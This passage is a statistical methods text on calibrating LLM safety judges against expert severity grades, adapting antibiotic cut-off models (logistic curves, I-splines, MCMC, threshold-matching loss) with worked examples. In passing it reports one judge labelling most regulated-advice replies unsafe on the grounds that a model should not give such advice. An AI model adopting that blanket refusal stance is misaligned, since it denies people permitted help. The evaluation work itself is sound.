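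P(label) = sum over true verdicts of P(true verdict) × P(label given true verdict)

Relabelling the verdicts as pass, borderline and fail would adapt this part of the model to safety grading. The judge would also need a matrix, because *BayesJudge* models only the judge's preference for the first or second response. Sensitivity and specificity, which Lee and colleagues use, form the simplest two-category version of such a matrix.

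With three categories, each rater's matrix has six free probabilities. *BayesJudge* assumes these probabilities are the same for every item and recommends its method for a fixed group of raters who each label many similar items.

The assumption that the expert and the judge make independent errors fails when severity varies within a category. Suppose that half of the failing outputs have a severity of 4.6 and half have a severity of 6. A single expert would miss 44% of the milder ones and 2% of the worse ones, or 23% overall. With its fail threshold at 54, the judge would miss 45% of the milder ones and 2% of the worse ones, also 23% overall. A model with one matrix for the expert and one for the judge assumes independent errors within the category, so it predicts that 5.4% of failures would be missed by both. The actual figure would be 9.9%, because both tend to miss the same mild cases.

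Without known correct answers, the true category in such a model is also whatever best fits all the labels together. *BayesJudge* tested this on news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated. Adding an LLM judge's verdicts to the other human labels raised prediction accuracy for a left-out expert from 43.7% to 65.3%, but lowered it for a left-out crowdworker from 68.9% to 42.3%. An evaluator who wants the experts to define the categories therefore has to check how much the judge's verdicts influence those categories.

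Discrete categories fit best when raters judge whether something is present and sometimes miss it completely. For harm that comes in degrees, modelling severity with noise uses the data better and needs fewer parameters.

### Errors that the judge repeats

The assumption that equally severe outputs always have the same expected score carries over least well from antibiotic testing, because it leaves out persistent judge error.

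The model needs one more term:

judge score = round(*g*(true severity) + persistent error + run noise)

Suppose the persistent error in the running example has a standard deviation of 6 points across outputs. Variances of independent errors add, so the judge's total standard deviation is √(9² + 6²) = 10.8 points instead of 9. The probability that the output with a severity of 3.8 gets a score of 47 falls from 0.044 to 0.037. With the fail threshold at 54, the judge misses 4.8% of outputs with a severity of 6, up from 2.3%.

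Rerunning the judge would never reveal the change, because the scores for any one output would still have a standard deviation of 9. Averaging several runs also helps much less than it appears to:

| Runs averaged | Judge's SD without persistent error | Judge's SD with persistent error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 10.8 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 7.2 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 6.0 |

A model that omits the judge's persistent error can reach wrong conclusions with high confidence. Suppose 20 runs of the judge on one output average 59 and an expert graded the output 4. If the model treats all of the judge's error as run noise, it gives the expert's grade almost no weight and estimates a severity of 4.84, with a 98% probability that the output is a fail. Including the persistent error changes the estimate to 4.43 and the probability to 43%.

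The extra term makes no difference if the judge scores each output once, both in the calibration set and in later use. The developer needs to separate persistent error from run noise if the calibration set contains several judge runs per output, or if they want to know whether more runs would help.

### How much of a judge's error persists

Run noise varies widely between judges. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two judges score responses to 29 questions 50 times and found that 44.7% of the variance in scores was run noise. The paper attributes the other 55.3% to real differences in quality, but that share would also include any error that recurred in all 50 runs. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) cites a study that found no run noise in open-weight judges running locally at a temperature of zero, which removes random choice from a model's output.

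Run noise can also appear to be zero because of a technical fault. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) analysed 350,000 judgments and found that the service relaying the requests had been saving responses. At first, the service answered 99.8% of repeat requests with an exact copy of an earlier response. Evaluators should check the identifiers of repeated responses before concluding that a judge is consistent.

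In safety testing, *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) scored scenarios from 0 to 100 and found that averaging ten runs kept a scenario's score stable to within about one point. Scores that stable could still be consistently off by 6 points.

Disagreement between judges gives a rough idea of how large persistent errors are. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for language models in the German public sector, had three judges score the same outputs. The standard deviation between judges was 0.100 to 0.221, depending on the metric, compared with 0.043 to 0.054 between runs of one judge. Some of this gap does not affect calibration. On one metric, one judge's scores averaged 0.075 higher than another's, and fitting a curve to each judge would remove a constant difference, leaving only disagreement about particular outputs.

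The clearest evidence comes from the graded response study, which estimated true quality from four versions of each judge's prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. On image-quality tasks, its reliability coefficient was 0.80–0.96, the highest range of any benchmark in the study. Yet the judges' scores for individual images had almost no correlation with human ratings. This design cannot detect an error that recurs under all four versions, because the error becomes part of the estimated quality. The study suggests that the judges may have been evaluating something different from what the people evaluated.

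### Which data identify the persistent error

Measuring the persistent error takes three kinds of data: repeat runs of the judge, repeat grades from the experts, and outputs that both have scored. In the running example with the extra error, a grader noise of 0.7 again gives true severity a variance of 1.44 and the curve a slope of 12 points per grade. Two steps remain:

1. The judge's scores have a variance of 324.4. True severity accounts for 12² × 1.44 = 207.4 of this, which leaves 117.
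2. Repeat runs show that 81 of the 117 is run noise. The remaining 36 is the variance of the persistent error, a standard deviation of 6.

Any mistake in the grader noise carries through to the persistent error:

| Assumed grader noise (SD) | Judge points per grade | Judge variance left over | Persistent error (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 11.0 | 134 | 7.3 |
| 0.70 | 12.0 | 117 | 6.0 |
| 0.80 | 13.4 | 93 | 3.4 |
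| 0.85 | 14.3 | 77 | None |

In the last row, the variance left over is smaller than the run noise alone, which can only happen if an earlier figure is wrong. The previous section showed that 100 pairs of repeat grades might narrow grader noise only to between 0.62 and 0.85, which is too wide a range to tell whether the judge has any persistent error. With 200 pairs and a range of 0.64 to 0.81, the standard deviation of the persistent error would be between 3.0 and 6.9 points, before allowing for sampling error in the other figures. A Bayesian model can carry this uncertainty through to the thresholds and rule out negative variances.

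The task is much easier when experts agree closely. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two local judges with nine annotators whose ratings had an average correlation of 0.967. It therefore concludes that inconsistency among the annotators is unlikely to be the main reason for any substantial disagreement between them and the judges.

Other judge models and prompts can reveal part of the persistent error without expert grades. Kishore demonstrates this with simulated ratings of 120 written requests by three models, each using four wordings of the same rubric and five runs per wording. The design is fully crossed, meaning that every model scores every request under every wording. A regression can then divide the variance into parts:

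| Source of variation in one judge's scores | Variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between requests that all models and wordings agree on | 1.089 |
| Models disagree about particular requests | 0.154 |
| Wordings disagree about particular requests | 0.052 |
| Combinations of model and wording disagree about particular requests | 0.072 |
| Run noise and anything unexplained | 0.108 |

The three middle rows recur on every run of a given model and wording, and they total 0.278, more than twice the run noise. For a single model and wording, the agreement between runs was 0.91–0.94, but the share of variance that would carry over to other models and wordings was only 0.74. Five runs raised that share to 0.78, whereas one run from each of three models raised it to 0.87. If the evaluator averages several models, the average becomes the cheap test, and the thresholds have to be set for it. *LLM Judges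 as Raters* (2026) applies a similar design to student essays, with repeated scores from several judges, and evaluates the judges' stability separately from their validity.

Comparing judges with each other cannot reveal an error that they all make. Kishore built such an error into the simulation by making every model score longer requests higher. This bias increased the variance in the first row of the table, where it looked like real quality. Kishore could detect it only by comparing the models' scores with human ratings. That comparison showed that the models added 0.23 points on a six-point scale for each standard deviation of length.

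Real judges share errors too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) selected cases in which a cheaper type of grading model was confidently wrong. LLM judges gave the same wrong answer in 86.5% of their verdicts on these cases, compared with 47.9% expected if errors were independent. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), averaging ratings from more people brought the result much closer to the overall human average, but averaging several LLM judges helped only modestly. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested predictions of the accuracy of a majority vote among similar judges. The predictions were typically off by 8–9 percentage points when they assumed independent errors, and by less than 1 point when they allowed for correlated errors.

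Judges from different developers share somewhat less of their error. Among five open-weight judges, Anand found 2.17 times as much disagreement between model families as within them, after removing differences in how the judges used the scale. An evaluator who uses other models to look for persistent errors should therefore choose models from several families.

When the evaluator can name a cause, such as length, the model can include it directly:

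judge score = round(*g*(true severity) + *b* × length + persistent error + run noise)

The coefficient *b* is the number of points that the judge adds for each unit of length among equally severe outputs. After fitting the model, the evaluator can subtract this effect from every new score, which leaves only the persistent error that length does not explain. In Kishore's simulation, length explained 20% of the variance in the difference between the models' average score and the human average. To find other causes, the evaluator can pick outputs whose average score over many runs lies far from the curve and ask more experts to grade them. If the new grades agree with the old ones, the judge has probably misread the output, and comparing several such cases may show what they have in common.

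## Fitting the monotone curve and the spread of severity

The calculations so far used a known curve for the judge, rising 12 points per grade of severity. In a real calibration, the evaluator has to estimate both the curve and the spread of true severity across outputs from noisy pairs of scores. The model's only firm assumption about the curve is that it is monotone, meaning that the judge's expected score never falls as severity rises.

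### What monotonicity provides and what it rules out

With a monotone curve, every output above the fail boundary has an expected score at least as high as an output on the boundary, so a single threshold can separate fails from the rest. Monotonicity also reduces overfitting by keeping a flexible curve from bending in the wrong direction to follow noise. DePalma notes that this makes estimates more efficient, because noise often hides a monotone relationship.

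For the disk test, the assumption of a monotone curve follows from physics, because the drug's concentration falls with distance from the disk, but nothing comparable forces a judge's scores to rise with severity.

Suppose that the judge in the running example reacts strongly to crude harm, such as threats and slurs, and weakly to harm that only an expert would notice, such as a dangerous drug dose recommended in a calm, professional tone. Its expected score is 12 points per grade for crude harm but only 5 for subtle harm. Suppose also that 10% of the outputs with a severity of 4 are subtle, compared with 80% of those with a severity of 6. The average expected scores are then

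severity 4: 0.9 × 48 + 0.1 × 20 = 45.2

severity 6: 0.2 × 72 + 0.8 × 30 = 38.4

The judge scores the worse outputs lower on average. A monotone curve fitted to these data would be almost flat between the two severities, and no threshold on the judge's score would separate them well. With the fail threshold at 54, the judge would flag only 0.4% of subtle outputs with a severity of 6.

Some evidence suggests that real judges differ in this way between kinds of harm. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six judges assess replies to two groups of queries, one about violence, crime and similar topics, and the other about automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance. The judges mostly agreed about the safety of replies in the first group. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5, unlike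 the other judges, called most replies unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. GPT-4o-mini gave every reply in the second group the same safety verdict in all six languages tested, which is a flat curve. These results make a non-monotone judge plausible, but the study had no expert grades and so could not measure whether any judge was non-monotone.

An evaluator can look for the problem by averaging the judge's scores at each expert grade. If the curve is monotone and the experts' noise is normal and independent of the judge's, these averages cannot fall as the grade rises, except by chance. A clear fall means one of these assumptions is wrong. A steady rise is weaker evidence that they hold, because noise in the experts' grades can hide a dip in the curve.

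Recalibrating the judge's scores does not help, because a monotone conversion cannot reorder the outputs, as Subasic and colleagues point out. The evaluator can instead fit a separate curve for each kind of harm. In the example, this would put the fail threshold at 54 for crude harm and 22.5 for subtle harm. Separate curves require a reliable way to tell crude harm from subtle harm. They also leave the judge much less precise on subtle harm, where 9 points of noise correspond to 1.8 grades, compared with 0.75 for crude harm.

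*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) offers an alternative for judges whose scores depend on a measurable feature of the text, such as response length. It uses a flexible regression to combine the judge's score with such features into one index, then fits a monotone curve from the index to the human label. The index can rank outputs differently from the raw score, and adding length improved the ranking in the paper's experiments.

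### The logistic curve

AI evaluators often fit monotone curves with isotonic regression. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) fitted a separate isotonic curve for each of three judges and each of four quality scores, using 300 expert-panel scores of model diagnoses and 30 panel evaluations of ward diagnoses. The judges had been stricter than the panel, so the curves raised their scores. Because the maximum stayed at 5, the raised scores covered a narrower range.

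Isotonic regression produces a staircase with as many steps as the data support, and it can overfit. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that isotonic regression memorized the calibration data when the scores took only a few distinct values, and it recommended smoother curves with few parameters. Isotonic regression also treats the expert labels as exact. DePalma and Craig use two smooth curves that fit into an errors-in-variables model, which allows for measurement error.

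One is a four-parameter logistic curve, which extends the symmetrical S-shape that Craig used in 2000. Written so that it rises with severity *s*, it is

*g*(*s*) = *β*₁ × *N* / (1 + *N*)

*N* = *w* × exp(*β*₃(*s* − *β*₂)) + (1 − *w*) × exp(*β*₄(*s* − *β*₂))

The curve climbs from 0 towards a maximum of *β*₁ and is halfway up at a severity of *β*₂. The other two parameters control its steepness, *β*₃ mainly below the halfway point and *β*₄ mainly above it. The weight *w* shifts gradually from one to the other:

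*w* = 1 / (1 + exp(*β*\*(*s* − *β*₂))), where *β*\* = 2*β*₃*β*₄ / (*β*₃ + *β*₄)

All four parameters are positive, and this choice of *β*\* keeps the curve monotone. When *β*₃ and *β*₄ are equal, the curve reduces to Craig's symmetrical version.

For a judge with a maximum of 100, a halfway point at a severity of 4, and steepness values of 0.8 and 1.6, the expected score is 21 at a severity of 2.5, 50 at 4 and 91 at 5.5. The score rises by 29 points over the 1.5 grades below the halfway point and by 41 over the 1.5 grades above it. The formula has no parameter for the lowest score, so an evaluator would have to add one if the judge gives even harmless outputs about 20 points.

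### The I-spline

The logistic curve has a single steep section, but a judge's scores might rise in two stages, for example once when a reply stops discouraging self-harm and again when it starts to give instructions. DePalma and Craig use I-splines for such shapes, as Qi had already done for this problem.

An I-spline is a curve that starts at 0, rises over a limited range of severity and then stays at 1. The fitted curve is a weighted sum of several of them:

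*g*(*s*) = *β*₁*I*₁(*s*) + *β*₂*I*₂(*s*) + … + *β*_B*I*_B(*s*)

Each weight is the number of points the judge's expected score gains over that I-spline's range. If no weight is negative, no term in the sum can decrease, so the curve is monotone.

The simplest I-splines are straight ramps between points called knots. With knots at severities of 1, 3, 5 and 7, a starting score of 10, and weights of 10, 50 and 5, the expected score is 10 at a severity of 1, 20 at 3, 70 at 5 and 75 at 7. The fail boundary at 4.5 is three quarters of the way up the middle ramp, so its expected score is 20 + 0.75 × 50 = 57.5. DePalma and Craig use cubic I-splines, which overlap and have no corners.

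With too few knots, the curve cannot follow the true shape, and with too many it follows the noise. Analysts often choose the number by comparing how well each version fits the data, but here the true values on the horizontal axis are unknown, and their estimates change throughout the fitting. DePalma and Craig therefore place a knot every half unit and control overfitting with a prior, a probability distribution that describes which weights are plausible before seeing the data. On an expert scale from 1 to 7, this spacing would give 16 weights.

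The prior is a random walk on the logarithms of the weights:

log *β*ⱼ₊₁ ~ Normal(log *β*ⱼ, *λ*)

The prior makes each weight likely to be close to the one before it, and working with logarithms keeps the weights positive. The smoothing parameter *λ* is the standard deviation of the change in the logarithm from one weight to the next. When *λ* is 0.2, neighbouring weights usually differ by a factor of less than 1.5, and when it is 1, they can easily differ by a factor of 7. The model estimates *λ* from the data, with a uniform prior between 0 and 2. Equal weights on evenly spaced knots give a curve that is nearly straight except near its ends, so the prior favours a steady rise unless the data indicate otherwise.

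DePalma and Craig also tried estimating the number and positions of the knots, using an algorithm that adds, moves and removes knots as it runs. This gave very similar cut-offs to fixed knots. DePalma found that movable knots sometimes made the curve swing wildly at one end, so fixed knots are safer.

### Bridge's linear link

A simpler link is available for LLM judges. Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, propose a model called Bridge, in which humans and the judge each have an underlying score for every output:

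judge's underlying score = *β* × human underlying score + *γ* × features

The features are measurable properties of the text, such as its length. Ordered cut points turn each underlying score into a rating, as in the graded response model. The judge's cut points can be unevenly spaced, so its ratings may rise unevenly with severity even though its underlying score rises linearly.

To fit Bridge, the evaluator obtains the judge's probability of giving each possible rating, either directly from the model or from repeated runs, and converts these probabilities into an underlying score. An ordinal regression then predicts the human ratings from that score and the features. Polo and colleagues tested Bridge on six judges and two datasets, using 20 to 320 human labels. Even without features, Bridge predicted human ratings better than the judges' raw probabilities did. With features, it showed that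 all six judges gave longer responses lower scores than humans did, whereas evaluators usually expect judges to favour longer responses.

Bridge needs few labels because it makes strong assumptions. Its equation determines the human score exactly from the judge's score and the features, so the model has no term for persistent error that the features do not explain. Polo and colleagues also simulated data for which the linear equation was wrong. The true value of *β* was 1, and making the effect of the features moderately nonlinear raised the average error in the estimate of *β* from 0.01 to 0.96, and the error in the predicted probabilities of human ratings from 0.002 to 0.077. Because the nonlinearity was in the effect of the features, the test does not show how Bridge would perform if the judge's score levelled off among severe outputs, a shape that the logistic curve and the I-spline can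 both represent.

### Estimating the spread of severity

The running example assumes that true severity follows one bell curve. Real outputs may form several groups, such as refusals, vague answers and full compliance. DePalma and Craig describe the distribution as a mixture of bell curves, each with its own mean, width and share of the cases.

A Dirichlet process lets the number of bell curves grow with the data instead of being fixed in advance. The model assigns outputs to groups, each with its own bell curve. The chance that the next output joins an existing group is proportional to the group's size, and the chance that it starts a new one is proportional to a parameter *α*. If *α* is 1 and 99 outputs already have groups, the next output has a 1 in 100 chance of starting a new group, before its own scores are considered. In DePalma's analyses, the number of groups rarely exceeded eight.

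The model estimates this distribution and the curve together because each depends on the other. In the running example, if an expert grades an output 4, the grade and the spread of severity give a best estimate of 3.7 for its true severity, with a standard deviation of 0.60 (ignoring rounding). If the judge also scores the output at 70, the estimate rises to 4.6 and the standard deviation falls to 0.47. The judge's score helps estimate severity only if the curve is known, and estimating the curve requires the severities.

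Qi avoided this circularity by estimating the distribution before the curve. DePalma compared joint fitting with a two-stage method similar to Qi's, on simulated data with five different curves. The two-stage curves had two to four times the average squared error of the jointly fitted ones. The two methods' cut-offs were mostly about equally accurate, but joint fitting did better when the dilution cut-offs lay towards the resistant end, where there were few strains. A safety evaluation usually has few outputs at the severe end, so joint fitting may also set the fail threshold more accurately. Part of the difference between the methods may arise because DePalma's two-stage version, unlike Qi's, ignored the estimated distribution when fitting the curve.

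If the curve has the wrong form, joint fitting can shift the estimated severities to offset the error, which distorts their distribution as well.

### How the sampling works

No formula gives the combined distribution of all the unknowns, so DePalma and Craig draw samples from it with Markov chain Monte Carlo. The algorithm starts with rough guesses and updates them in turn, thousands of times. In an AI evaluation, each round would have four steps:

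1. Propose a small random change to each output's severity, and accept or reject it.
2. Propose new weights for the curve, and accept or reject them.
3. Do the same for the smoothing parameter *λ*.
4. Update the mixture of bell curves to match the current severities.

The algorithm decides whether to accept a change by comparing how probable the new and old values are. For example, the output from the previous section has an expert grade of 4 and a judge score of 47. If its current severity is 3.0 and the proposed one is 3.8, those two scores are 4.8 times as likely at the proposed severity. A severity of 3.8 is 0.80 times as common as 3.0 in the running example, so the new value is 4.8 × 0.80 = 3.8 times as probable as the old one. The algorithm accepts this change because it always accepts a change when this ratio is above 1. It would accept the reverse change with a probability of 1/3.8,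 or 26%. Over many rounds, each output's severity keeps changing, but it is usually at the values that best explain the output's scores.

DePalma and Craig ran 12,000 rounds, which took about three minutes per dataset, and discarded the first 6,000 because they depend on the initial guesses. Each remaining round contains a complete curve and distribution, which determine a pair of cut-offs under a rule described in the next section. The probability of a pair is the share of these rounds that produce it.

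### How well the two curves recover known cut-offs

DePalma and Craig compared the logistic curve and the spline on simulated strains, for which they knew the correct cut-offs. They used four combinations of a true curve and a distribution of concentrations. For each combination, they generated 200 datasets of 1,000 strains and tried two sets of dilution cut-offs.

The simulated data followed the model's assumptions. Every strain's true diameter lay exactly on the curve, the noise was normal with standard deviations given to the fitting program, and the errors of the two tests were independent. The results therefore compare the curves under ideal conditions. They provide no evidence about judges with persistent errors or judges that tend to make the same mistakes as the experts.

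The table shows how often the most probable pair of disk cut-offs was exactly right, and how often it was within 1 mm.

| True curve | Dilution cut-offs | Logistic, exact | Spline, exact | Logistic, within 1 mm | Spline, within 1 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −6, −4 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Straight line | 0, 2 | 82% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Four-parameter logistic | −2, 0 | 89% | 74% | 100% | 100% |
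| Four-parameter logistic | 0, 2 | 71% | 52% | 100% | 96% |
| Two steep drops | −1, 1 | 3% | 44% | 91% | 97% |
| Two steep drops | 1, 3 | 0% | 40% | 18% | 93% |
| Three steep drops | −1, 1 | 0% | 37% | 0% | 95% |
| Three steep drops | 0, 2 | 0% | 38% | 0% | 92% |

When the true curve was a straight line or a logistic curve, the logistic model and the spline both nearly always came within 1 mm of the correct cut-offs, and the logistic model was exact more often on the logistic data. When the true curve dropped in several stages, the logistic model found the exact cut-offs in 0–3% of datasets, while the spline found them in 37–44% and came within 1 mm in at least 92%.

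An error of 1 mm is about half the standard deviation of the disk test's noise. For the judge in the running example, the equivalent error would be about 4 points. Choosing the spline when a logistic curve would have been adequate therefore does little harm, but choosing a logistic curve when it is inadequate can put the thresholds far from their correct values.

The wrong curve also distorted the estimated distribution of concentrations, as expected when the two are fitted jointly. The logistic model's average squared error for the distribution was about 6 times the spline's for one staged curve and about 12 times for the other. Using 500 strains instead of 1,000 made both models only slightly less accurate.

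### When the middle of the scale is empty

Those results depend on having enough data near the cut-offs. In another simulation, DePalma and Craig used 500 strains in two well-separated clusters, with almost none in between. They again generated 200 datasets for each true curve, this time with one pair of dilution cut-offs in the gap and one near each cluster.

| True curve | Position of dilution cut-offs | Logistic, exact | Spline, exact | Logistic, within 1 mm | Spline, within 1 mm |
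|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Lower cluster | 40% | 13% | 96% | 72% |
| Logistic | Gap | 46% | 0% | 88% | 5% |
| Logistic | Upper cluster | 71% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Two steep drops | Lower cluster | 60% | 9% | 94% | 18% |
| Two steep drops | Gap | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two steep drops | Upper cluster | 64% | 0% | 100% | 95% |

For cut-offs in the gap, the logistic model was exact in 46% of datasets when the true curve was logistic. When the true curve was not logistic, neither model ever came within 1 mm. The logistic curve has so few parameters that two clusters determine its path between them, but that path is right only if the assumed shape is right. The spline makes no such assumption, and it fits each cluster separately and joins the two with a smooth line. It did poorly even for most cut-offs near a cluster, partly because flexible curves are unreliable at the edges of the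 data.

Safety data can easily have this form, because models often either refuse a harmful request or comply fully. In the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini answered most queries about violence with refusals or standard disclaimers, while the judges recorded almost no refusals in its replies to queries about regulated advice.

Suppose an evaluator's outputs cluster at severities of 1.5 and 6, where the judge's expected scores are 15 and 80. The fail boundary is at 4.5, where a straight line between the clusters gives an expected score of 58, but monotonicity only guarantees a score between 15 and 80. The judge might score partial compliance almost the same as a refusal or almost the same as full compliance, and the two clusters would look identical in both cases.

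Grader noise can hide such a gap. With the noise in the running example, an expert would give a grade of 3 or more to about 8% of outputs with a severity of 1.5. Among 400 refusals, about 31 would appear borderline or worse. Counting borderline grades therefore overstates how much data there is in the middle, and the evaluator should look at the estimated distribution of true severity instead.

When few strains lie near the cut-offs, DePalma advises setting the disk cut-offs "as conservatively as possible". In a safety evaluation, this could mean passing only outputs that score like clear refusals and sending everything in the gap to experts. It is better to fill the gap by collecting borderline outputs, as described earlier, or by writing prompts that tend to produce partial compliance.

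### Two real datasets

DePalma and Craig also fitted both models to two datasets from CLSI, the American standards body. The first number in each pair is the largest diameter that counts as resistant, and the second is the smallest that counts as susceptible.

| Drug | Strains | CLSI's cut-offs (mm) | Logistic model | Spline model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ertapenem | 948 | 18, 20 | 19, 23 (99%) | 18, 21 (51%) or 18, 22 (49%) |
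| Pradofloxacin | 312 | 19, 24 | 17, 25 (46%) or 17, 26 (30%) | 16, 23 (53%) or 16, 22 (28%) |

For ertapenem, the logistic model fitted an almost straight line, while the spline was wavy. DePalma and Craig take this as a sign that the true relationship is not logistic and recommend the spline's cut-offs, which are also closer to CLSI's. For pradofloxacin, both fits looked reasonable, but few strains lay near the dilution cut-offs, so DePalma and Craig prefer the logistic model. Its most probable pair of cut-offs leaves 7 mm of intermediate diameters, compared with 4 mm for CLSI's.

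Nobody knows the correct cut-offs for these drugs, so the comparison cannot show which model is more accurate. CLSI used the error-rate bounded method and also considered other factors, such as keeping cut-offs similar across related drugs.

Each percentage is calculated as if the chosen model were correct, so it leaves out the uncertainty about the curve's form and the other modelling choices. For ertapenem, the logistic model gave a probability of 99% to a pair of cut-offs that the spline model practically ruled out. In his 2013 thesis, DePalma analysed what appear to be the same data with an earlier version of the logistic model, which gave a probability of 100% to 17 and 21 mm.

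### Choosing between the curves

DePalma and Craig recommend fitting both models and comparing the probable cut-offs. If these largely overlap, the choice hardly matters. If they don't, the next step is to plot the two curves. A clear difference in shape suggests that the logistic form is wrong and favours the spline, with three exceptions:

- If the cut-offs are near the ends of the data, they prefer the logistic curve, because the spline is unreliable there.
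- If many results near the cut-offs are censored, they also prefer the logistic curve. It can extend beyond the observed range, whereas their version of the spline ignores censoring.
- If there is a gap in the data near the cut-offs, they prefer the logistic curve but warn that its cut-offs may still be poor.

They are cautious about choosing a model by a single measure of overall fit. In their simulations, a good fit near the cut-offs mattered more than a good fit everywhere. The usual Bayesian measure, the deviance information criterion, is also misleading when only one of the models being compared accounts for censoring.

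The exceptions may be more common than the rule in AI evaluations, because expert scales are short and a boundary is often close to one end and to censored grades. An evaluator who wants to use a spline on such a scale should first add the correction for censoring from the previous section. If the two curves still give clearly different expected scores at a boundary, the evaluator can have experts grade more outputs with severities close to it, since those outputs distinguish the two curves.

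## Choosing thresholds by matching classification probabilities

The evaluator still needs a rule for choosing a pair of thresholds from the fitted model. DePalma and Craig use Craig's rule from 2000, under which the cheap test should classify cases correctly about as often as the reference test does. A developer can instead assign a loss to each kind of mistake and choose the thresholds with the lowest expected loss. The two rules can give very different thresholds from the same fitted model.

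### How often each test is right

The probability that a test puts an output in the correct category depends on the output's true severity, *s*. In the running example, the formulas are:

| True category | Probability that one expert is right | Probability that the judge is right |
|---|---|---|
| Pass (*s* below 2.5) | Φ((2.5 − *s*) / 0.7) | Φ((*L* − *g*(*s*)) / 9) |
| Borderline | Φ((4.5 − *s*) / 0.7) − Φ((2.5 − *s*) / 0.7) | Φ((*U* − *g*(*s*)) / 9) − Φ((*L* − *g*(*s*)) / 9) |
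| Fail (*s* above 4.5) | 1 − Φ((4.5 − *s*) / 0.7) | 1 − Φ((*U* − *g*(*s*)) / 9) |

*L* and *U* are the judge's pass and fail thresholds, *g*(*s*) = 12*s* is its expected score, and 0.7 and 9 are the two noise levels. The formulas ignore rounding in the judge's scores. If the judge returned whole numbers and 54 were the lowest failing score, *U* would be 53.5.

Anyone who programs the antibiotic version from the 2018 paper has to correct a sign. The disk test classifies a resistant strain correctly when the zone is no wider than the resistant cut-off *D*, which has probability Φ((*D* + 0.5 − *g*(*m*)) / *σ*), where *g*(*m*) is the strain's true diameter and *σ* is the disk test's noise. DePalma and Craig print + *g*(*m*) instead. For a cut-off of 18 mm and a true diameter of 20 mm, the correct formula gives 24% and the printed one practically 100%. A program with the misprint would treat the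 disk test as perfect on resistant strains whatever the cut-off. DePalma's thesis has the same misprint in its main formula but the correct sign in a simulation formula, so the published results are probably sound.

### The matching loss

DePalma and Craig choose the cut-offs that minimize

loss = ∫ min(0, P(judge right) − P(expert right))² × *w*(*s*) d*s*

where *w*(*s*) is the distribution of true severity. At each severity, the loss takes the amount by which the judge falls short of the expert and squares it. If the judge is right more often than the expert, the minimum is 0 and that severity adds nothing. The integral then averages the squared shortfalls, giving common severities more weight than rare ones.

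The next table shows this calculation for three pairs of thresholds, using one severity from each category. For simplicity, the last row is the unweighted sum of the squared shortfalls.

| True severity | Expert | Judge, 30 and 54 | Judge, 31 and 53 | Judge, 28 and 57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 3.5 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Summed loss | | 0.0013 | 0.0047 | 0.026 |

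With thresholds of 30 and 54, the judge is slightly worse than the expert at all three severities because it is slightly noisier. Moving the thresholds inwards to 31 and 53 makes the judge better than the expert at severities of 2 and 5, but this does not offset its shortfall at 3.5, which grows from 3 to 7 percentage points. Squaring the shortfalls makes the larger one count more than five times as much. With thresholds of 28 and 57, the judge instead recognizes borderline outputs more often than the expert does, but misses many clear passes and fails.

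Over the whole severity distribution, the loss is lowest with thresholds of about 30 and 54.5. The fail threshold is slightly above 54 because there are more borderline outputs just below the boundary than failing ones just above it. This effect is much weaker than under disagreement counting, which puts the fail threshold at about 61. Under the matching loss, a threshold of 61 would make the judge much worse than an expert at recognizing fails, and its improvement on borderline outputs could not offset that.

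### The half-step shift

The evaluator has to decide where the true categories begin before calculating whether a test is right. DePalma and Craig modified Craig's procedure to allow for upward rounding. They lowered the true cut-offs by half a step, so recorded cut-offs of −1 and 1 correspond to true cut-offs of −1.5 and 0.5. Without noise, a reading of −1 comes from a value between −2 and −1, and −1.5 is the middle of that range.

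However, the reading changes from susceptible to intermediate at a true value of −1, and from intermediate to resistant at 0, so the test's intermediate range is only one step wide, while the true intermediate range is two. A strain at −1.4 is truly intermediate under this definition, but the dilution test calls it intermediate only 26% of the time. The disk test therefore has a low accuracy to match for such strains. It has a higher one to match for strains just outside the range, since the dilution test correctly calls a strain at −1.6 susceptible 80% of the time. According to DePalma and Craig, CLSI's disk cut-offs differ from theirs partly because CLSI does not distinguish between true and recorded cut-offs.

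The half-grade shift doesn't suit expert grades that round to the nearest whole number. It would lower the recorded cut-offs of 2 and 5 to 1.5 and 4.5. The upper value is right, but the lower one is a full grade too low. An output with a severity of 2 would count as borderline, and the 76% of experts who passed it would count as wrong. It makes more sense to put each boundary where the most likely expert verdict changes, at 2.5 and 4.5.

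### From one pair of thresholds to a distribution

The calculation so far assumes a known curve. In practice, the evaluator repeats it for each round of sampling, using that round's curve and severity distribution. A pair's probability is the share of rounds in which it has the lowest loss.

For pradofloxacin, the full distribution from DePalma and Craig's logistic model adds two less probable pairs to those in the previous section:

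| Resistant at or below | Susceptible at or above | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mm | 25 mm | 46% |
| 17 mm | 26 mm | 30% |
| 18 mm | 26 mm | 15% |
| 18 mm | 25 mm | 8% |

No pair of cut-offs has a probability above one half, but the uncertainty is small in practice because no cut-off varies by more than 1 mm. The resistant cut-off is 17 mm in 77% of rounds. A committee that prefers 26 mm to 25 mm for other reasons could choose it without contradicting the data.

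A judge that scores from 0 to 100 has many more possible pairs of thresholds. If the uncertainty about each threshold had a standard deviation of 2 points, even the most probable pair would have only about a 4% chance of being right. Reporting that pair alone would be misleading, so the evaluator should also give an interval for each threshold. Choosing the pair with the lowest average loss over all rounds is also safer than choosing the one that most often ranks first, because the average includes the size of the loss in rounds where a pair is wrong.

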